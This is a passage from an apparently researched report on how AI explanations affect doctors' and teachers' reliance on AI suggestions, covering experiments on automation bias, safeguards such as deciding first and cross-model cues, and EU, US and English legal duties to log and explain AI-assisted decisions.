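Whether the explanations were worth showing depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Out of every 100 decisions, adding a written explanation to the bare prediction led to about 4.0 more correct answers where the AI was right and about 1.1 fewer where it was wrong. The explanations therefore do more good than harm unless the extra mistakes are nearly four times as harmful as the ones avoided. They might be, because most of the overall improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, and a missed melanoma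 is far worse than an unnecessary trip to the doctor.

How these explanations were made helps explain the result. One model classified the photograph, and another, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for the classification, even when it was wrong. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ambiguous ones. When the classifier called one harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match in shape, and a lay person could easily look at the mole and agree.

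Written explanations also weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the explanations often made people more confident in a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more hesitant explanation might do less harm.

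#### Did the doctors really resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the three most likely diagnoses from a photograph. The share of cases in which their first choice was correct rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the explanations added to the gain in accuracy.

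Wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects against bad advice, but the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the value of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. With the written explanations, but not with the bare prediction, the doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy much more closely than it had without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, although the experiment offered neither option.

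### Wrong advice and convincing citations

Wrong advice does lower the scores of doctors who start from a higher level. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

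Doctors given flawless AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

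The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. It also varied only the advice, so it can't show whether a different explanation would have helped them catch the errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at what doctors do with supporting evidence. They built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, 46 physicians went through three steps:

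1. They answered the question alone.
2. They saw the system's answer with its citations, and judged whether each passage supported the answer.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The most interesting cases are those where the doctor and the system had disagreed and one of them was right:

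| What the doctor did | Judged at least one citation supportive | Judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and adopted the system's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Started right and rejected the system's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When doctors thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer 15 times out of 23. This counts against the argument that people can rely on explanations they are able to check, because these doctors had to rate every passage before they could continue. Chanda and colleagues had hidden the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so prestige was not the cause. They suggest that the doctors could not reliably tell whether a passage contained the fact that settles the question or was only about the right disease or drug.

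The numbers in the bottom row are small, and nobody randomly assigned good and bad citations. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing the system's answer. Some may already have found the answer convincing and rated the citation generously as a result. In that case, their change of mind partly explains the rating. An experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with different kinds of citation could separate these possibilities, and Chanda and colleagues call for one.

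### An explanation format that seemed to help

The main contrary evidence comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's diagnosis in a different format: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

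Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the steps helps doctors find errors in the model's diagnosis.

The study's figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the short answer 30.6% of the time, so the steps didn't make them any better at rejecting bad advice. The step-by-step group also got better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the study's cases from 75% to 80%. That group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were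 equally right or equally wrong.

The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes gave a brief reason for the diagnosis, so the trial mostly compares more explanation with less.

The clearer finding is that radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point to older research showing that the more options a list contains, the less likely people are to think of a missing one. If that is what happened, it is a concern for the case of the missing scan, because a plan with four sensible items, each with a sound reason, might look more complete than a plan with no reasons. The doctors in these trials also had a specific question to answer, whereas the doctor who signed the follow-up plan had no prompt to think about the nodule.

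#### Doctors who ignore good advice

People also reject suggestions they should accept. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians given a language model in addition to their usual resources did not do significantly better than those without one, although the model alone had a median score of 92%.

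*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but also put in less effort when the prediction was confident. A confidently worded explanation could reduce effort in the same way. This would do the most harm when the AI is confident but wrong, because a tired doctor would then have the least reason to look again.

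### Deciding first and other safeguards

One possible remedy for anchoring on an AI's suggestion is to make people commit to an answer before they see it. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing the AI's prediction either before or after participants made a first decision. Final accuracy was about the same. Some participants never got a case right when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, this group was 8.4 percentage points larger when the prediction came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations.

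That measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Each lay participant saw only two wrong predictions, and someone who is bad at recognising moles can miss both without deferring at all. Still, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues got less encouraging results for that approach in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They set up GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Of 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 saw it afterwards. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, against 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

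These results are less contradictory than they look. GPT-4 alone scored around 90% on these cases, so clinicians who relied on it early mostly benefited. Deciding before seeing the model's advice is a safeguard against wrong advice, but it may reduce accuracy somewhat when the advice is nearly always right. A hospital choosing between these approaches needs to know how often its own model is wrong and how serious those errors are.

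Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw that any clinic could repeat by accident. Doctors in the group that decided first gave the AI their own answers along with the case. In 48% of a sample of those cases, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor might mistake this repetition for a second opinion. Sending the model the case without the doctor's answer would avoid this.

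Doctors can still be persuaded by the system after making their own decision. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician wrote down an answer before seeing the system's, but they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong.

#### Warning people about particular cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a different safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the second was a score and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating by three language models from different families.

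Physicians who saw traffic-light cues based on ratings from other models scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a better result than most explanations have achieved, which makes sense because a rating from other models is new evidence about an error, whereas an explanation from the model that made the error tends to support it. The traffic light also takes almost no effort to read and directs physicians' attention to the cases that need it.

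The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. It probably also overstates how well the traffic light works, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all the models tended to leave out repeat scans, the light would stay green when a scan was missing.

A general warning about AI error is easier to provide than an explanation. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. A warning on every screen may also lose its effect after a few weeks, and a single-session experiment can't test for that.

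### What happens when teachers see a suggested mark

There is much less evidence on teachers than on clinicians. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest experiment here, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and then gave a mark of their own. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

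When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. The effect of the AI label estimated with the study's statistical model was 0.30 points, or 22%, which is larger than the 0.20-point gap between the raw averages. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

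An extra 0.3 of a point is small, but it always affects students whose work deserves more. The contested mark could be such a case if the history essay was worth 14, since the teacher may have been slower to correct an 11 from software than an 11 from a colleague. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most, and they are probably the most likely to volunteer for a pilot.

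Teachers let more of the AI's harsh mark stand than the human colleague's, even though they rated the AI well below the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness. Within the harsh condition, though, teachers who thought the AI more capable corrected its mark less.

The experiment has two limitations. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so it measures the effect of the AI label, not the full effect of seeing the 5. The exercise also had right and wrong answers, with the correct ones pointed out, whereas an essay makes it much easier for teachers to persuade themselves that a suggested mark is about right.

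If teachers do anchor on AI marks for essays, they may also adopt a systematic error. The University of Cambridge describes a report on AI marking of university essays in which every AI system pulled marks towards the middle. Essays that people had marked at 75 out of 100 got several points less on average, and essays at 50 got several points more. A teacher who anchored on these suggestions would mark the strongest students too low and the weakest too high. Together with the Greek result, this suggests that the strongest students have more to lose, because it is the harsh suggestions that teachers correct less when they come from an AI.

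Following an AI's suggestions can help when the AI is usually right. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports that teachers classifying exam questions by the type of thinking required tended to follow a model's suggestions and became more accurate. The model was right 95% of the time, so the study mostly tested the effect of correct advice. Most of the model's errors were on questions that ask students to analyse, and teachers who followed its incorrect suggestions would have repeated those errors.

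None of this shows what a written rationale adds to a suggested mark. Goulas and colleagues registered a trial on that question in September 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*. They planned to recruit about 1,500 school teachers and show them student work with no AI mark, an AI mark, or the same mark plus context from the mark scheme and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the marks would be wrong, so the trial could show whether a rationale helps teachers reject bad suggestions or just makes them more convincing. It would also measure workload and how much teachers' marks differ. The registry entry contains no results. Another registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI*, varies the student's name to see whether access to AI reduces or increases bias in marking.

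A school that plants wrong AI-suggested marks to test its teachers' attention could test rationales at the same time, by showing them to only half of the teachers and comparing how often each group corrects the wrong marks and how long they take. Asking the teachers whether they liked the rationales would be easier, but it would not show whether the rationales made their checking better or worse.

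## What laws and regulators require to be recorded and explained

A school can test whether rationales improve its teachers' marking, but the law determines what it owes a student who appeals. Those obligations depend on where the school is, what kind of tool it used and when it used it.

Laws on AI-assisted decisions require one or more of four things: a record of events, a description of the system, reasons for an individual decision, or a human decision-maker. A law that requires one of these often doesn't require the others.

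### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026.

The product rule, Article 6(1), covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation is on the list. The use rule, Article 6(2), covers the purposes listed in Annex III, and several of these concern schools and health services:

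- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests
- evaluating, for a public authority, who is eligible for healthcare services
- sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients

The essay marker evaluates learning outcomes, so it falls under Annex III. Annex III less clearly covers a detector of AI-written text when a school runs it on coursework, because the annex's wording refers to tests.

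A provider can use an exception in Article 6(3) to argue that its tool poses no significant risk. The exception can apply, for example, if the tool only does preparatory work for an assessment or improves the result of work a person has already completed. It never applies to a tool that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them. A marking tool may well do this.

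The teacher's confirmation of the 11 probably doesn't help the provider either. The law firm Freshfields reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) as meaning that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the guidelines aren't binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them. A tool that checked marks only after teachers had settled them would have a better claim to the exception.

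The clinic's assistant isn't listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so it is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally does. A scribe that only writes up the visit probably isn't a medical device, but an assistant that proposes follow-up tests arguably is. The classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material.

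### Logs for at least six months

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The log must capture events that help people spot risks, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention helping a patient or student find out what happened.

The Act does not list what a log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs for those systems must include details such as the start and end of each use. The Act has no such list for marking tools, so it does not expressly require their providers to save the prompt, the suggested mark or the reasoning trace. MedLog's nine fields go well beyond what the Act requires.

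Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. When the provider runs the software on its own servers, the school may control very little of the log, so it would be wise for the contract to specify which logs each party keeps.

In the case of the missing scan, the six months would have ended in November 2025, eight months before the patient complained. A regulator could argue that six months is too short for the purpose of a tool that plans follow-up care, but the Act doesn't specify a longer period for medicine.

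Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. National authorities can demand this documentation and, on a reasoned request, the logs that the provider controls. The Act gives patients and students no equivalent right to see the logs.

### Information for deployers and human oversight

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the hospital or school to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

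Providers must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could say that its tool has no such ability. All of this information goes to the school, which might not pass any of it on to the student.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are meant to make good checking possible, but they don't guarantee that a doctor with 50 seconds to spare will notice a missing scan.

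A deployer must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The student would therefore learn that software had suggested the mark. The patient has no equivalent right under this provision because the clinic's assistant is outside Annex III.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation legally becomes the provider of a general AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A school that adopted an ordinary chatbot for marking could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation and logging capability that it would normally expect from a supplier.

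### The right to an explanation, and who lacks it

Article 86 gives individuals their main right under the Act to reasons for a decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

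The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the model's internal calculations. For the contested mark, the school would have to explain how its teachers use the suggestion and what the 11 was based on.

The right does stop at Annex III, so most AI medical devices fall outside it:

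| Tool | Why it is high-risk | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Essay marker | Evaluates learning outcomes (Annex III) | Yes, if the mark matters enough |
| Emergency triage system | Annex III, and perhaps also as a medical device | Yes |
| Assistant that plans follow-up care | As a medical device (Annex I), if it needs outside assessment | No |
| Scribe that only writes up the visit | Probably not high-risk | No |

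Under the Act, a student with a disputed essay could demand an explanation, but a patient whose nodule had doubled in width could not. This difference is hard to defend as a ranking of harm. The patient may have other remedies under medical law, but those vary between countries.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is also enforced less strongly than the logging rules. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching listed provisions, including the general duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is not listed, so the consequences of refusing an explanation depend largely on the penalties each country sets. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority.

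### The new dates

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards and guidance companies needed were late, as were some of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, European Parliament briefing, 2026). The Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

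| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit for products that other EU law already regulates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, including marking and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for Annex I products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

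It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amendment postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which applies from the general date of August 2026. Since the right depends on the high-risk classification, which doesn't yet apply, the most natural reading is that nobody can use it before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

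The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas explains that one unit lawfully on the market before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A school could therefore buy an older marking tool in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86. But tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Language models change often, so people will probably dispute whether replacing the model inside a tool is a significant design change.

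Medical devices remain in the high-risk regime, as the law firm Reed Smith confirms, but that could change. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, and the July amendment moved machinery there. Niestadt reports that European doctors' representatives warned in the debate that revising the medical device rules could make the Act's safeguards inapplicable to their field too.

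### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here would usually be the clinic or school.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a controller makes such a decision, Articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them.

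In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how an automated decision must be explained to the person it affects. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer must receive an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that shows which personal data the assessment used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either.

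The Court suggested that it might be enough to give the person a counterfactual, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a fully automated essay mark, the school might report that the tool would have suggested 13 if the essay had been 200 words longer. The phrase "actually applied" also requires something close to a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one.

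A company acting as data controller can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against that of the person affected.

#### When a human in between changes the answer

If the teacher reads the essay, considers the tool's suggested mark of 11 and independently decides to give it, the decision isn't solely automated, so the restriction in Article 22 doesn't apply. The school then has no clear duty to explain the tool's logic. The same is true for a doctor who really reviews a draft plan.

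A decision still counts as automated if a person merely clicks "confirm". European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. An exam board whose staff almost always adopted the marks suggested by an AI could face the same argument, but whether the courts would extend the ruling to marking or medicine is unsettled.

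So the log entry showing that the teacher took just over two minutes could affect the student's rights as well as the appeal. The GDPR requires the school to explain less about the tool when teachers check its output more carefully. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, even if they aren't based "solely" on it. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation.

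#### Getting a copy of the record

People have a broader right under Article 15 to a copy of their personal data, regardless of how the organisation reached its decision. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are both personal data. A suggested mark and its rationale closely resemble an examiner's comments, so the student could probably obtain them too. The patient could likewise ask for any parts of the stored prompt and draft that concern them.

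People have a narrower right to see the rest of a log. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at their data. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know when and why employees had looked, but not normally the employees' names.

A controller usually has one month to answer a request, and can extend this by two months for complex ones. The right covers only data that the organisation holds, so it doesn't require a clinic to log the prompt. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, which limits a clinic's ability to fill gaps in its records by storing everything. These rules may also change, as Niestadt notes that the package containing the AI Act amendments included a separate proposal to amend the rules on personal data.

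### United States: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 86. Its closest rule for clinical software works as an incentive for the software's maker. Since December 2016, federal law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four conditions:

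1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2022 version, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. For the fourth, it recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, underlying logic and data, and validation results. The professional should also see relevant patient information, including any gaps in the data. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the professional has no time for a real review.

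The FDA previously expected software that it doesn't regulate as a device to offer a list of options. In the new version, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that analyzes a radiologist's written report might meet all four conditions, while software that analyzes the scan itself would fail the first. Software that fails a condition can still be legal, but its maker may have to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices. The condition that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation protects their ability to judge it, but doesn't give patients a right to see that basis or require anyone to log it.

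#### Health records and the federal "model card"

American hospitals' record-keeping duties come mainly from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Its security rule requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but doesn't specifically require them to save prompts or drafts. Patients can get copies of records used to make decisions about them, generally within 30 days. A draft plan that the doctor signed seems more likely to count as such a record than a file of search rankings.

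A separate rule covers health-record software certified by the US government, which many hospitals and doctors need to avoid lower Medicare payments. Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, inputs, training data, known risks, tests of fairness and accuracy, and update schedule. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include language models that make recommendations.

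In December 2025, the federal health-IT office proposed removing these model-card requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. The requirements stay in force until a final rule changes them. A hospital should check the current certification criterion before relying on the list, and could write the items it wants into its contract either way. Even the full list describes a model in general, so it would not show why one plan lacked a scan.

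#### Student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) lets parents inspect their child's education records at schools that receive federal education funding. The right passes to the student at 18 or on entering college. The student with the contested mark is 17, so a parent would normally need to make the request. The school must provide access within 45 days and must also answer reasonable requests to explain the records.

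An education record is one that directly relates to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A log entry that links the student's number to a suggested mark of 11 seems to fit, even if it sits on the vendor's server. There are two arguments against this:

- FERPA excludes notes that a teacher keeps alone as a memory aid. A log that the vendor or other staff can open is unlikely to qualify.
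- In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that papers marked by classmates were not yet records that the school maintained. A school could say the same of a passing suggestion that no system stored.

FERPA doesn't require a school to create an AI log or, generally, to keep one. But a school can't destroy a record while a request to see it is outstanding. Parents can also ask the school to correct an inaccurate record, but they can't use this process to argue that an accurately recorded grade should have been higher.

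### England: a person has to judge the work

England's main rule on AI marking requires a human decision-maker. It applies to the about 240 awarding organisations that issue regulated qualifications, and to schools when they mark work for those qualifications. It does not cover ordinary classwork.

Ofqual wrote to the awarding organisations in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker breaks its existing rules. Ofqual (2024) gave legal and precautionary reasons in its policy paper on AI. The rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks arise could make results unfair when students' opportunities depend on them. Better evidence about accuracy might answer the precautionary concern, but the legal requirement would remain until Ofqual changed its rules.

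Ofqual distinguishes AI from computer marking that uses criteria fixed by human experts and can't adapt beyond them. In December 2023, it advised that using AI as the only invigilator of a remote exam was unlikely to comply, for reasons like those behind the sole-marker rule.

Ofqual replaced its policy paper on 16 July 2026 in response to a request from three government ministers. It now puts more emphasis on safe innovation, productivity and growth, alongside managing risks to qualifications. However, BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, includes Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach "remains the same". The new paper covers awarding organisations' use of AI and how students' use of it affects assessment.

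The sole-marker rule can be hard to apply when a teacher approves marks suggested by software. Software that issued the 11 with no teacher involved would clearly break the rule, and a teacher who marked the essay before seeing the suggestion would clearly comply. A teacher who confirms thirty suggestions without reading the essays has not judged any of them. This seems to conflict with the requirement for human judgement, although it would be difficult to prove.

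The rule doesn't entitle the student to the tool's reasons, but the UK's version of the GDPR might. As reformed by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, that law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the same question about the teacher's role arises there. England's product safety standards for classroom AI set separate expectations, mainly for suppliers.

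### The duties by what they ask for

| Duty | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| **A record** | | |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: log events and keep the logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 for Annex III; August 2028 for Annex I |
| GDPR, Article 15: give people a copy of their personal data | Controllers | May 2018 |
| HIPAA: record activity in systems with patient data; give patients access to their records | US healthcare providers and insurers | In force |
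| FERPA: let parents or students inspect education records | US schools with federal education funding | In force since the 1970s |
| **A description of the system** | | |
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and interpretation | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US health-IT certification: 31 source attributes | Developers of certified record software | January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 |
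| **Reasons for one decision** | | |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployers of Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure | Probably December 2027 in practice |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15: meaningful information about the logic involved | Controllers that make solely automated decisions | May 2018; main ruling in February 2025 |
| FDA condition: let a professional review the basis of a recommendation | Makers that want their software excluded from device regulation | December 2016; current guidance from January 2026 |
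| **A human decision-maker** | | |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: enable and assign human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22: no solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions | Controllers | May 2018 |
| Ofqual: AI may not be the sole marker | Awarding organisations in England, and schools that mark for them | Confirmed in September 2023; approach unchanged in July 2026 |

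## Whether a language model's output can meet a duty to explain

Suppose the student with the contested mark asks the school for the real reason for the 11. One argument says that the school can't give it, because a language model suggested the mark:

1. An organisation owes the people affected by its decisions the real reasons for them.
2. When a model influenced a decision, the real reasons include what drove the model's output.
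3. No current method reliably reports what drove a language model's output.
4. So an organisation can't meet its duty to explain a decision that a language model influenced.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, and clinics and schools would have to keep language models out of any decision they might need to explain.

### Whether the duty is to give real reasons

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that opaque AI conflicts with patient-centered medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. A student likewise needs to know the reasons for a decision before choosing whether to appeal it.

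A sound justification would serve some of these purposes even if it played no part in the decision. A patient deciding whether to have a scan, for example, needs to know about the nodule rather than the software. But if a teacher gives a low mark because of a student's surname and later finds that the mark scheme supports the mark, the student still has grounds for complaint. The school therefore owes the student at least enough of the real reasons to reveal an improper one.

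Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), rejects the claim that legitimate institutions may use only explainable AI. On this view, institutions owe the public reasons for permitting a tool, and a hospital could give them by publishing the tool's test results. Those results may be enough to defend buying the software, but they don't address a student's suspicion that their surname affected their mark.

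### Whether the model's reasons are part of the decision

Whatever caused the model's suggestion is part of why the student got 11 if the teacher had been leaning towards 13 and lowered the mark because of the suggestion, but not if the teacher had settled on 11 before seeing it.

An explanation of what drove a model's output could describe billions of multiplications or a few facts about the student's essay. Teachers aren't expected to describe the activity of their neurons when they explain a grade. The student wants to know whether particular things affected the grade, such as the essay's length, the paragraph on the third page or the name at the top.

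No method can give a complete account of what caused a language model's output. The model's own explanations are not reliable enough either, since some of those that Mayne and colleagues tested misled every predictor. But a school with access to the model can get good evidence on a narrow question by changing one detail of the input and running the model again. So the lack of a complete account rules out a duty to explain everything behind an output, but not a duty to find out whether a particular factor mattered.

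### Using only models that people can read

Rudin (2018) proposes changing the model instead of relaxing the duty in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation produced by a second model can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the original. If it matches 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read its calculation.

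Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant could check those rules by hand and spot an error in their recorded age.

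Rudin suggests a law that would forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

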